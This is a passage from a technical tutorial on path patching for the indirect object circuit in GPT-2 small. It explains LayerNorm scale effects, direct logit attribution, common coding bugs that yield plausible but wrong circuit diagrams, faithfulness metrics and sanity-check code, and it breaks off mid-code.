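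Wang and colleagues took the same precaution in their knockout experiments, where they replaced a head's output with an average. They computed a separate average for each template because a position's grammatical role varies between templates. *attribution_path_patch.py* avoids mismatched pairs by generating each ABC prompt from its original sentence.

### Mixing ABBA and BABA prompts

Each template has an ABBA version, with the indirect object first, and a BABA version, with the subject first. The order changes three of the five positions in the example sentence:

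| Order | IO | S1 | S1+1 | S2 | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 1 | 3 | 4 (went) | 9 | 13 |
| BABA | 3 | 1 | 2 (and) | 9 | 13 |

One dataset can contain both name orders as long as the code finds each position by its role, as `s1` and `s2` do. Averaging by raw index causes the error. If the dataset has equal numbers of both orders and S1+1 is fixed at index 4, half the patches are applied at the token after the indirect object. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 would then score about half their usual values in stage 4, while stages 1 to 3 would be unaffected.

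TransformerLens has activation patching functions, with names ending in `by_pos`, that return a separate score for each raw index. On a mixed batch, the effect at S1+1 would be split between indices 2 and 4 and look weaker at each. Index 1 would combine the indirect object in half the prompts with the subject in the other half, and effects of opposite sign could cancel.

### Positions in automated circuit discovery

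Wang and colleagues define a component of their circuit as a head at a particular position. Their 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads but only 1.1% of its pairs of heads and positions, so including the position makes the claim much more specific. Automated circuit searches have usually ignored position and given each edge a single score for the whole sentence.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with summing an edge's scores across positions. An edge that scores +10 at one position and −9 at another has a total score of 1, so it looks unimportant. An edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

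They measured both problems on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges by the sum of absolute scores across positions and again by the sum of signed scores. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%. As a control, they applied one method to different subsets of the data, which changed the list by only 3.9%, so sampling noise explains little of the difference. For the second problem, they compared summing the absolute scores with taking the largest one, and the lists differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% for the control. The treatment of positions therefore changes the ranking, but these comparisons don't establish which ranking is correct.

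Their method scores every edge separately at each position. It also adds edges between positions, through a head's query at one token and its keys and values at the same or earlier tokens. For ABBA prompts this gives a graph of about 593,000 edges, whereas *Beyond Patching* gives a figure on the order of 10,000 for GPT-2 small without positions. Testing each edge with its own forward pass would take a lot of compute, so the method uses gradient estimates.

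The largest reported gain is on the Greater-Than task, where the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Position-aware circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits to reproduce the model's behaviour about as well. Part of this gain comes from how the comparison counts edges, because an ordinary circuit that needs an edge at one position must include it at every position. Position-aware circuits also did better on the indirect object task, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. Such comparisons depend on how the experimenter removes the rest of the model, and *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reports that a more precise method makes the indirect object circuit look much less faithful.

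To handle prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each sentence into labelled spans, such as "subject", and add up the scores within each span. "War" and "Black Plague" can then have the same label. A language model can also divide the sentences. When it was given information about which tokens mattered to the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human divisions.

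The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues analysed ABBA and BABA prompts as separate datasets. A single set of spans could cover both orders only if IO and S1 shared a span, which would mix their signals. The model was also more accurate on ABBA prompts (92.5%) than on BABA prompts (87.1%).

Position-aware discovery has not become standard. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared 75 circuits from five models and found that circuits with different edges could carry out the same computation. Their edges connect components without regard to token position, and they say they did not test for specialization at particular tokens.

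## LayerNorm and the scale of a head's contribution

A patch passes through the LayerNorm in front of the receiver, so patching a head changes both the head's own contribution to the receiver's input and the number by which LayerNorm divides the whole residual stream.

### The formula

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the standard definition. For a stream `x` of `H` numbers,

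```
mean  = (x_1 + ... + x_H) / H
scale = sqrt( ((x_1 - mean)² + ... + (x_H - mean)²) / H + ε )
LN(x) = γ * (x - mean) / scale + β
```

In GPT-2 small, `H` is 768. `ε` is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and `γ` and `β` are learned vectors that act on each number separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the division as a mapping onto a sphere. The division preserves the vector's direction, but before `γ` and `β` are applied, the result always has a length of about 27.7, the square root of 768, however long the stream was.

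In their appendix, Wang and colleagues print the LayerNorm formula without dividing by `H`, which gives a vector of length 1. This is harmless if the learned weights include the missing factor, but GPT-2's stored weights assume the standard formula. A student who codes the final LayerNorm as printed would get a logit difference of about 0.13 instead of 3.56, ignoring `β`. The percentage scores would hardly change, because the patched and original values shrink by the same factor.

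### Recomputing or freezing the scale

A residual stream of (2, −2, 1, −1) has a mean of 0 and a scale of √(10/4), or 1.581. If `γ` is 1, `β` is 0, and the receiver's readout is the sum of the first and third coordinates after LayerNorm, the readout is 3/1.581 = 1.897.

One head contributed (2, −2, 0, 0). Without it, the stream is (0, 0, 1, −1), whose scale is 0.707. If LayerNorm recomputes the scale, the readout is 1/0.707 = 1.414, which is 25% lower than with the head included. If the experimenter freezes the scale at 1.581, the readout is 0.632, which is 67% lower.

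The gap depends on what replaces the head's output. All three cases below start from the same stream and the same readout of 1.897:

| Head's contribution | Replacement | New stream | Readout, scale recomputed | Readout, scale frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2, 0, 0) | nothing | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1.414 | 0.632 |
| (2, −2, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, 0, −2) | 0.816 | 0.632 |
| (−1, 1, 0, 0) | nothing | (3, −3, 1, −1) | 1.789 | 2.530 |

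In the second row, the replacement adds nothing to the readout, but the stream shrinks less, so the two versions are closer. This is one reason to prefer activations from an ABC prompt to zeros. In the third row, the head was lowering the readout. Removing it raises the readout if the scale is frozen but lowers it slightly if the scale is recomputed, so the two scores have opposite signs. A change of sign is less likely in GPT-2 small, where a single head makes up much less of the stream than in this example.

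In the most extreme case, a patch shrinks the residual stream vector without changing its direction. If (3, −1, −1, −1) shrinks to a third of its length, the recomputed LayerNorm scale also shrinks to a third, so the receiver's input doesn't change. If the scale is instead frozen at its original value, every readout falls by two-thirds.

The LayerNorm scale is another mediator, which an experimenter can freeze to measure how much of the receiver's original input came from the head, or recompute to find what the receiver's input would be if the head's output were different.

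Wang and colleagues recompute the scale, and they list the effect of the LayerNorms among the things they do not understand about the circuit.

The scale matters for queries too. A smaller scale enlarges the whole query apart from its bias. That widens the gaps between attention scores and sharpens the head's attention. A sender can therefore get a score on a Name Mover's query just by changing the length of the stream at END. To remove this part, a student can convert the query recorded in pass C before using it in pass D:

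```
q_frozen = bias + (q_recorded - bias) * scale_C / scale_B
```

Here `scale_B` and `scale_C` are the scales of the stream entering the receiver's layer in passes B and C.

### The exact link to direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution uses a single run, without patching, to estimate a head's effect on the output. It projects the head's output onto the unembedding vector of a token, or onto the difference between two such vectors. Under certain conditions, this gives exactly the same result as path patching.

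Let `r` be the final residual stream at END with its mean removed, and `σ` its scale. Let `u` be the unembedding vector of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, each multiplied by `γ`. The logit difference is then

```
y = r·u / σ + c
```

where `c` is a constant for the two names that comes from `β`. Now suppose the sender's output at END changes from `h` to `h'`, and write `Δ` for `h' − h`, again with its mean removed. If the experimenter freezes all the other heads and all the MLPs, nothing else in the sum changes, and the new stream is `r + Δ`. With `σ` frozen as well,

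```
y_frozen = (r + Δ)·u / σ + c
y_frozen − y = Δ·u / σ
```

Patching a head changes the logit difference by the change in the head's output, projected on `u` and divided by the scale `σ`. The head's direct logit attribution is `h·u / σ`, so the patching effect equals the attribution of `h'` minus the attribution of `h`. On an ABC prompt, a Name Mover copies an unrelated name, so `h'` should have little projection on "Mary" minus "John". The patching effect is therefore close to the negative of the attribution of `h`.

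When the scale is recomputed and becomes `σ'`, a second term appears. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive it for a single logit, and the same steps give, for the logit difference,

```
y_new − y = (σ/σ' − 1)(y − c) + (σ/σ')(Δ·u / σ)
```

The first term is the rescaling of what was already there, and the second is the head's own change, also rescaled. In the four-number example, `σ/σ'` is 2.236, the first term is 2.345 and the second is −2.828. Their sum, −0.483, takes 1.897 to 1.414.

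If a patch makes `σ/σ'` equal to 1.02, so that the original scale is 2% larger than the new one, the rescaling in the first term alone adds about two percentage points to the score. That is as large as the 2% threshold Wang and colleagues used to select the Backup Name Movers, so a head that writes nothing about either name can show a faint effect in the stage 1 heatmap.

This code, which uses the functions and the `freeze_mlps` list from earlier, computes both versions for one sender:

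```python
R = "blocks.11.hook_resid_post"
W = model.unembed.W_U                        # (768, vocabulary), includes γ
u = (W[:, io_ids] - W[:, s_ids]).T           # (batch, 768)

def end_stream(hooks=()):
    _, rec = run(orig_tokens, hooks, record=[R])
    x = rec[R][:, -1]
    return x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)

def scale(x):
    return (x.pow(2).mean(-1) + 1e-5).sqrt()

r = end_stream()
new_r = end_stream(pass_c_hooks(sender) + freeze_mlps)

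frozen     = ((new_r - r) * u).sum(-1) / scale(r)
recomputed = (new_r * u).sum(-1) / scale(new_r) - (r * u).sum(-1) / scale(r)
```

Both results are in logits, with one value per prompt. Without `freeze_mlps`, `recomputed` is Wang and colleagues' stage 1 effect before conversion to a percentage. `frozen` is still meaningful in that case, but `new_r - r` includes the MLPs' responses, so it no longer equals the change in the head's output. The LayerNorms before those MLPs also recompute. GPT-2 small has 25 LayerNorms, one before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding, so anyone reporting a "frozen scale" should name the LayerNorms they froze.

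### How far attribution and patching differ in practice

Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect of removing a head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the LayerNorm scale. They measured both on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of general text, each 512 tokens long. In GPT-2 small, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

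That figure may overstate the problem for the indirect object task. The rescaling term grows with the quantity being measured, and a difference between two names is smaller than a typical top logit. In the sentence where "Mary" had a logit of 18.09 and a lead of 2.74 over "John", a ratio of 1.02 would shift the logit by about 0.36 and the lead by about 0.05, ignoring biases. Baroni and colleagues also subtracted the head's output without replacing it, which usually changes the scale more than a patch from a matched prompt would.

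On the indirect object task, the two methods identify nearly the same heads. In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, direct logit attribution gives large positive values for heads 9.6 and 9.9 and large negative values for 10.7 and 11.10, which agrees with stage 1. Head 10.7 alone makes the wrong name about seven times more likely relative to the right one. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares path patching with direct projection on the unembedding for individual neurons in GPT-2 small, on a year-completion task, and reports the same pattern with different magnitudes. The choice of method therefore seems to matter more for the size of an effect than for which components stand out.

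Baroni and colleagues also removed the problem by replacing each scale with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuning the model in between. After 300 steps, GPT-2 small without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, compared with 3.01 for a copy fine-tuned in the usual way. In the new model, attribution and direct effect agree exactly. A student could run path patching on it to see which conclusions depend on the scale. However, it is a different model, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using it as a stand-in for the original.

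### Folded weights and the division that remains

The older TransformerLens processing simplifies GPT-2's LayerNorms when it loads the model. It multiplies `γ` into the next weight matrix and moves `β` into the next bias. It also centres the weights that write to the stream, so there is no mean left to subtract. LayerNorm still divides by the scale even with `fold_ln` on, because the scale depends on the input and no fixed matrix can reproduce it.

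A student who believes otherwise projects a head's output on `u` and stops there:

```python
effect = (delta * u).sum(-1)               # wrong: no division
effect = (delta * u).sum(-1) / scale(r)    # right, for a frozen scale
```

In the four-number example, this gives the head a contribution of 2 instead of 1.265. The whole readout is 1.897, so the head appears to supply 105% of it rather than two-thirds. The ranking of heads on any one prompt doesn't change, because the same divisor is missing from every head's contribution, but an average over prompts gives too much weight to prompts with a large scale.

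Students can pick up this mistake from published formulas. Ferrando and colleagues leave the final LayerNorm out of their account of the output step, so their formula for attributing a logit difference does not divide by its scale. Wang and colleagues also plotted unscaled projections against attention weights. They acknowledge this in a footnote and report that more complicated ways of including LayerNorm gave similar plots and correlations. The plots were meant to show whether a head writes more of a name when it attends more to that name, which does not require effects in units of logits.

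### Using the ABC prompt's scale

The sender's replacement output comes from the ABC prompt, but it enters the stream of the original prompt. A frozen scale must therefore come from the original prompt too. The mistake is easy to make with cached attributions:

```python
effect = (h_abc * u).sum(-1) / scale(r_abc) - (h * u).sum(-1) / scale(r)   # wrong
effect = ((h_abc - h) * u).sum(-1) / scale(r)                              # right
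```

Suppose a head writes (2, −2, 0, 0) on both prompts, so that patching it does nothing. If the ABC stream is (4, −4, 2, −2), its scale is 3.162. The first line then gives 2/3.162 − 2/1.581 = −0.632, although the correct effect is 0. TransformerLens' `apply_ln_to_stack` can produce the same error. It is a cache method that applies the scale stored in that cache, so calling it on the ABC cache divides by the ABC prompt's scale.

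### Normalizing one head's output by itself

Calling `model.ln_final` on a head's output to include LayerNorm is an easy mistake to make. It divides the output by its own standard deviation instead of the residual stream's, which erases the difference in scale between a head with a large output and one with an output near zero.

In the example, the head's (2, −2, 0, 0) has a scale of 1.414 and gets a readout of 1.414. The rest of the stream, (0, 0, 1, −1), also gets 1.414. These wrong shares add up to 2.828, whereas the correct shares are 1.265 and 0.632, which add up to 1.897. A head that wrote only (0.02, −0.02, 0, 0) would also get about 1.414. In GPT-2 small, the resulting heatmap would show many heads with effects of similar size, including heads that contribute almost nothing.

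Wang and colleagues do something similar in their copying test for the Name Movers. The choice is reasonable there because the test depends only on how the tokens rank, and dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

### Adding a difference after LayerNorm

In edge patching by subtraction, the replacement belongs before the receiver's LayerNorm:

```python
x = layer_norm(stream) + (h_abc - h)     # wrong
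x = layer_norm(stream + (h_abc - h))     # right, scale recomputed
```

The wrong line adds a vector in raw-stream units to one that LayerNorm has already divided by its scale. Removing (2, −2, 0, 0) after the division takes the readout from 1.897 to −0.103, when it should be 1.414 with the scale recomputed or 0.632 with it frozen. The error multiplies the frozen-scale effect by the scale. It should get worse with depth, since residual streams tend to grow through the layers. Rushing and Nanda cite earlier work that found this growth to be exponential. The error would therefore make late receivers such as the Name Movers seem to have much stronger inputs than early ones.

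Dividing the difference by the original scale before adding it repairs the line and gives the frozen-scale result.

### Frozen and recomputed scores in one figure

A student may quickly compute stage 1 with direct logit attribution and the later stages with path patching, then draw all the results as arrows on the same thickness scale. The scores aren't comparable, because attribution uses a frozen LayerNorm scale, which path patching recomputes. A helpful head also has a positive attribution but a negative patching score. In addition, attribution doesn't use an ABC prompt and excludes routes through the MLPs.

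A figure that uses one method throughout avoids these problems. If a student wants to show both methods, plotting one against the other for the same heads is more informative than combining them, because the points' distance from a straight line shows how much the scale and the MLPs matter.

### Self-repair through the final LayerNorm

Researchers use the term self-repair for compensation like that of the Backup Name Mover Heads. Rushing and Nanda found that LayerNorm can have the same effect without a backup component.

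They used general text instead of a single task, and models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For one head at a time, they replaced its output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit of the correct next token. They defined self-repair as the change in that logit minus the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses all of it and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They then subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs from the self-repair and attributed the remainder to the final scale.

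LayerNorm repairs the logit when the scale falls, because the remaining contributions are then divided by a smaller number. Rushing and Nanda measured how often the scale fell when they replaced the output of head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest. It fell on 90.66% of these tokens when the replacement was an output from other text, on 98.75% when it was the head's average output, and on all of them when it was zeros. They suggest that the output of a head with a strong direct effect tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream. Removing it therefore shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to lengthen it again.

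Across models and layers, they estimate that the final LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. This estimate is rough. The ratio of repair to direct effect is enormous on some tokens, so they capped it between 0 and 100% before averaging. They note that the result might partly mean that LayerNorm repairs more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. Neither version can be applied to the indirect object task without measuring it there.

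Path patching freezes the other heads, but this kind of repair can still happen because the final LayerNorm's scale still adjusts. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing LayerNorm, avoiding zeros as replacement values, or using path patching to keep interventions closer to the model's normal operation.

More recent work suggests that the scale does not account for the Backup Name Movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three Name Movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other heads by how much more their removal mattered afterwards. The ranking placed a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time. Freezing the normalization sharpened this signal, though it should have weakened it if the backups' new importance were only a by-product of rescaling. Removing other sets of three heads that disturbed the output about as much did not reveal the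 backups.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They argue that a component's response to an ablation follows a straight line whose slope exists before the ablation. A "counterweight" normally opposes a signal, so its opposition disappears when the signal does, which looks like repair. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect object circuit fit the line, and all seven were counterweights. If they are right, path patching already excludes this source of repair whenever the counterweight is a frozen head, but the score still includes the change in the final LayerNorm scale.

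## How faulty code produces a believable circuit diagram

Code with one of these errors usually still produces a heatmap with a few strong cells on a pale background, just as correct code does. In stage 1, only five of the 144 heads have large effects, and most of the others score near zero whether the code is right or wrong.

Suppose a correct program gives heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 scores of −20%, −12% and −8%, gives 10.7 and 11.10 scores of +15% and +10%, and gives every other head zero. A faulty program returns the same scores, except that each of the four S-Inhibition heads gets −5%. The two heatmaps in this invented example have a correlation of 0.95, so they are hard to tell apart by eye. If the student draws an arrow for every score larger than 2% in magnitude, the first program produces five arrows to the logits and the second produces nine.

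The diagram doesn't show how close each head was to the cut-off. A head at −2.2% gets an arrow and a head at −1.8% gets none, although they differ by only 0.014 logits on a baseline of 3.56. A bug that halves all the scores can therefore delete arrows, and a bug that adds a little to each can create them. Heatmaps can also hide errors in size. If the plotting code scales the colours to the largest value, a heatmap of halved scores looks identical to the correct one, and a stage with no real effects shows its noise in full colour.

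Students also know the answer in advance. *The IOI circuit & activation patching* lists what they should see, with heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 strongly positive and 10.7 and 11.10 strongly negative. A student who finds these five heads has little reason to keep looking for bugs. But the list is for activation patching, which yields the same five heads as stage 1 without freezing anything, so finding them can't show that the freezing works.

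The next three traces follow a bug through to the finished diagram. They are predictions based on the published circuit, except where a source is named.

### Heads in between left unfrozen

If the freezing hooks fail in every stage but the sender's patch works, stage 1 becomes activation patching. The diagram then shows arrows from the S-Inhibition heads straight to the logits, because their effect through the Name Movers is counted as direct. Heads that write at S2 or S1+1 can also affect the logits, because `pass_c_hooks` patches the sender at every position.

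| Receiver | Correct senders | Possible extra senders |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | Name Movers, Negative Name Movers | S-Inhibition, Duplicate Token, Induction, Previous Token |
| Name Movers' queries | S-Inhibition | Duplicate Token, Induction, Previous Token |
| S-Inhibition values | Duplicate Token, Induction | Previous Token |
| Induction keys | Previous Token | none of these classes |

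If every extra effect passes the cut-off, a diagram with six arrows between classes becomes one with fourteen. It still contains the same 15 heads, so a student who compares its heads with the published list finds a perfect match.

Some evidence supports part of this prediction. TransformerLens' worked notebook patches heads one at a time without freezing and finds Duplicate Token and Induction heads among the important ones. arena-in-12-weeks' *Finding circuits in language models*, a course page from 2026, computes the logit difference from the residual stream after each layer. The difference stays near zero until layer 7, and almost all of it comes from the attention heads in layer 9. As the page notes, a head in layer 7 or 8 can therefore contribute little to the answer directly and still matter through later heads. A diagram with a thick arrow from the S-Inhibition heads, which are in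 those two layers, to the logits would wrongly show this indirect effect as a direct one.

The Name Movers' arrows may also be too thin, because the unfrozen Backup Name Movers can make up for part of what a patched Name Mover loses. A reader could then conclude that the S-Inhibition heads write the answer and the Name Movers only help.

### Original and ABC prompts exchanged

If a student exchanges the two batches of tokens at the start, each patch inserts a head's normal output into a run that lacked it. A helpful head then raises the logit difference. Suppose the correct patch would lower it by 0.71 and the reversed one raises it by the same amount. What the heatmap shows depends on the replacement prompts and the divisor:

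| Replacement prompts | Baseline after the exchange | Change in logits | Percentage of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the second subject changed | −3.55 | +0.71 | −20% |
| ABC, mean slightly above zero | 0.05 | +0.71 | +1,420% |
| ABC, mean slightly below zero | −0.05 | +0.71 | −1,420% |

In the first row, the negative baseline cancels the change of sign, so the student sees the correct score. The very large percentages in the last two rows should raise suspicion.

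The most believable wrong diagram comes from plotting the change in logits, or from dividing by a fixed 3.55. The Name Movers then score around +20% instead of −20%. Under Wang and colleagues' convention a positive score marks a harmful head, so the student labels 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as heads that work against the right answer, and 10.7 and 11.10 as the heads that produce it. The diagram is believable because this circuit does contain strong heads that work against the right answer, which a reader might question in most other circuits.

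Stage 2 goes wrong in a different way. The names in an ABC prompt are Sarah, Tom and James, so changing a Name Mover's query can redirect its attention from one of them to another, but it can't make the head copy "Mary" or "John". The difference between those two logits therefore barely changes. The stage shows almost no effect in raw logits, but it may seem to show one in percentages, since a random shift of 0.005 logits on a baseline of 0.05 is 10%, the size of a real effect. arena-in-12-weeks gives the same warning about small denominators for the recovery score used in activation patching.

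### A patch at the wrong token

If a student counts positions without a start token but runs the model with one, stage 3 comes out nearly blank, and the Duplicate Token and Induction heads do not appear.

The faulty code raises no error, and an empty heatmap can be a legitimate result in this circuit. Wang and colleagues found one for the queries of the S-Inhibition and Induction heads. A student can read the blank stage 3 heatmap the same way and wrongly conclude that no earlier head matters to the S-Inhibition heads' values.

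The diagram then has nine heads, and the S-Inhibition heads seem to detect the repeated name on their own. Their attention patterns appear to confirm this, because about half their attention from END goes to the second "John". The student can't begin Stage 4 because they have no Induction heads to use as receivers.

If only the last stage is wrong, with the keys patched at S1 instead of S1+1, the diagram has 13 heads and lacks only the Previous Token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. The student might then claim that GPT-2's Induction heads work without Previous Token heads. That claim would contradict the standard account of induction and could be mistaken for a discovery.

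### Why a high faithfulness score does not confirm the arrows

The natural next step is to test the finished circuit as a whole. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it does the task about as well as the full model. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over ABC prompts, then measured the logit difference again. It fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's value.

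This test treats the circuit as a list of heads and positions. The heads on the list keep all their connections to one another, including those the diagram leaves out. Two diagrams with the same heads at the same positions therefore get the same score even if their arrows differ, so the eight false arrows from the unfrozen heads would not lower the student's score. The nine-head diagram would probably score badly, because the test knocks out the heads that detect the repetition.

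A good score is easy to get, even for a list of heads. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a naive one of 13 heads, made up of the Name Movers, the S-Inhibition heads, the Previous Token heads and two heads each from the Induction and Duplicate Token classes. The naive circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. One plausible reason is that the naive circuit leaves out the Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit difference, and this offsets the effect of leaving out other heads.

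A commenter on the LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports a similar effect from pruning other models, where one can get almost any result by ablating important components whose effects cancel, given enough components to choose from. This informal observation concerns a different method, but it fits the naive circuit's good score.

Wang and colleagues added a second criterion, completeness, to catch what faithfulness misses. If a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task, a diagram that shows only one of them is faithful. But if the experimenter removes that circuit from both the diagram and the model, the diagram can no longer do the task, but the model still can. The incompleteness score is the difference between the diagram's logit difference and the model's after the same heads are removed from both, and it should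 be small for every choice of heads.

The 26-head circuit had a small incompleteness score when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, while the naive circuit clearly failed these tests. They then searched greedily, adding one head at a time to maximize the score, and found sets that scored up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The naive circuit did about equally badly in this search. The published circuit is therefore better than the naive one but still incomplete, so a student whose circuit matches it has only an approximation.

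### How far the score moves with the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested the same circuit again in *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024). They kept the heads and changed details of the measurement:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of heads | substantially higher |
| Use values from single ABC prompts instead of averages | lower, though not significantly so for connections |
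| Ablate at every token position, ignoring the circuit's positions | lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | higher |
| Test on BABA prompts instead of ABBA | higher |
| Average per-prompt percentages instead of logit differences | substantially higher |

The version that ablates connections and respects token positions comes closest to what Wang and colleagues claim. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the whole model did. Other versions scored below 0%, which means the circuit favored the wrong name. In a post of the same title, Miller and colleagues report that averaging over only about four prompts reproduces the original 87%. They suspect that averages over so few prompts are noisy and push the model towards particular wrong answers.

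The scores also vary widely between prompts, which the average does not show. The middle half of the scores spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which the circuit and the model differ most. They found that the indirect object circuit fails to match the model even on ordinary sentences from the task.

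Variengien, a co-author of the 2022 paper, later applied a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It replaces every activation that should not matter if the hypothesis is true, and here it preserved only the direct interactions between heads in the circuit. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original, with a spread of ±64 percentage points. Variengien's best guess is that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths, but that many other paths matter too. Causal scrubbing differs from the paper's test in several ways, so the drop from 87% to 22% does not reflect the arrows alone.

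A diagram that differs from a published one may still be correct, because the right circuit depends on the method used to replace a connection's value. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose correct algorithm they know, because a program compiled it. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Replacing its value with zeros destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but replacing it with a value from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection is left out.

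### Descriptions in published work

The papers students turn to for guidance can describe path patching loosely. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, looked for the heads that let GPT-2 small choose between "walks" and "walk". The section on path patching describes replacing a head's activation with its value on a counterfactual prompt and measuring the change in the logit difference. It doesn't specify a receiver or mention freezing, and the results section says the scores were "computed via activation patching". As described, the procedure measures total effects, although the heatmap's caption uses the phrase "direct impact".

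The description leaves open whether the code froze anything, but the consequences are smaller than the label suggests. The strongest head is 11.7, and the second and fourth strongest are also in layer 11. No attention heads come after layer 11, so freezing later heads would not change these three scores. It could change the scores of heads in earlier layers, such as 0.8 and 1.0. Africa uses the scores to rank heads for a search, which does not require arrows between them, and states that the project had an 80-hour limit.

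*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes the freezing correctly, but one sentence about signs conflicts with the method it describes. The paper studies how GPT-2 medium completes syllogisms and uses path patching to find which heads feed head 11.10. This head is unrelated to head 11.10 in GPT-2 small. The appendix describes replacing clean activations with corrupted ones, so a negative score marks a helpful head. The results caption also describes negative heads as helpful, but attributes this to replacing corrupted activations with clean ones, which would normally give helpful heads positive scores.

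This looks like a slip in the caption, since both passages describe the method as noising and give a negative score the same meaning. It gives no reason to doubt the results, but a student who codes from the caption would patch in the wrong direction. The risk is greater because the activation patching in the main text does insert clean activations into corrupted runs, so the paper contains both sign conventions.

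Short definitions can also mislead students. The arena-in-12-weeks glossary defines path patching as isolating a path "while holding the rest of the activation fixed". Taken literally, this would freeze the MLPs as well, and a student who also applied the definition in pass D would score every sender at zero.

### How common these errors are among students

The evidence on which errors are most common is weak. *The IOI circuit & activation patching* claims in a single remark that most bugs are swapped variables, but it gives no counts and doesn't explain the basis for the claim. The remark may reflect teaching experience, but it can't support a ranking of errors. The newer page from arena-in-12-weeks doesn't repeat it. That page also makes path patching optional and tells students to stop before it, so the reports they hand in would reveal little about errors in pass C or pass D.

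Forum threads about padding and forward hooks are somewhat better evidence that particular errors happen, because users posted their code or its output. The threads don't show how often these errors happen, and they are about general programming with language models, not path patching.

An error in teaching code could spread to students' own experiments. For example, a comment in the code on the arena-in-12-weeks page says that TransformerLens pads on the left, so index −1 is always END. The library's documentation lists right padding as the default for the class the code uses. The mistake has no effect on that page, because its eight sentences are the same length and need no padding. But a student who copied the function and ran it on all 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates would read most of the logits at a padding token instead of at END.

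## Sanity checks and which errors each one catches

A student can test a path patching program without looking at the published circuit, because the algorithm requires some scores to be zero and others to equal the result of a simpler method. Scores may differ from these values by a rounding error, which should stay below about 0.01% of the logit difference. The eight checks below reuse the functions and caches from the earlier code and assume prompts of equal length.

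### Scores that must be zero

Replacing a value with itself changes nothing. If the replacement values also come from the original prompt, every sender should score zero for every receiver:

```python
keep = abc
_, abc = run(orig_tokens, record=Z)                     # same prompt
print(score_to_queries((8, 6), name_movers))            # 0
abc = keep
```

A non-zero score means that the code copies a value from the wrong head or token, or that two runs of the model on the same text differ. The runs can differ if the student loaded the model differently for the two caches or left dropout on.

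A sender in a later layer than its receiver must also score zero, because the model has already computed the receiver by the time the sender writes. The same holds for two heads in the same layer.

```python
print(score_to_queries((10, 7), [(9, 6), (9, 9)]))      # late sender: 0
```

Head 10.7 is a good choice because it has a strong direct effect on the logits, so if its patch is still active in pass D, the score will be clearly positive instead of zero.

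### What pass C holds fixed

With every head frozen at its original output, the model should return its original logits. The obvious way to test this is to run the original prompt, but then the test also passes when the freezing hooks do nothing at all. Running the ABC prompt is much stricter:

```python
logits, _ = run(abc_tokens, pass_c_hooks((None, None)))       # no sender
print((logits[:, -1] - orig_logits[:, -1]).abs().max())       # freeze all: 0
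```

Both prompts end in "to", so the residual stream at END starts from the same embedding. Only attention heads can bring in information from other positions, and all 144 of them now write their original outputs. The model must therefore predict "Mary" even though the prompt names Sarah, Tom and James, and it won't do so if the freezing fails.

A more direct test is to inspect what the heads write in pass C. The recording hooks have to come after the editing hooks here, because `run` normally records each head before the edit.

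```python
def pass_c_outputs(sender):
    out = {}
    def save(z, hook, name):
        out[name] = heads(z).clone()
    late = [(n, partial(save, name=n)) for n in Z]
    _, rec = run(orig_tokens, pass_c_hooks(sender) + late, record=[R])
    return out, rec[R]

out, _ = pass_c_outputs((8, 6))
for l in range(12):
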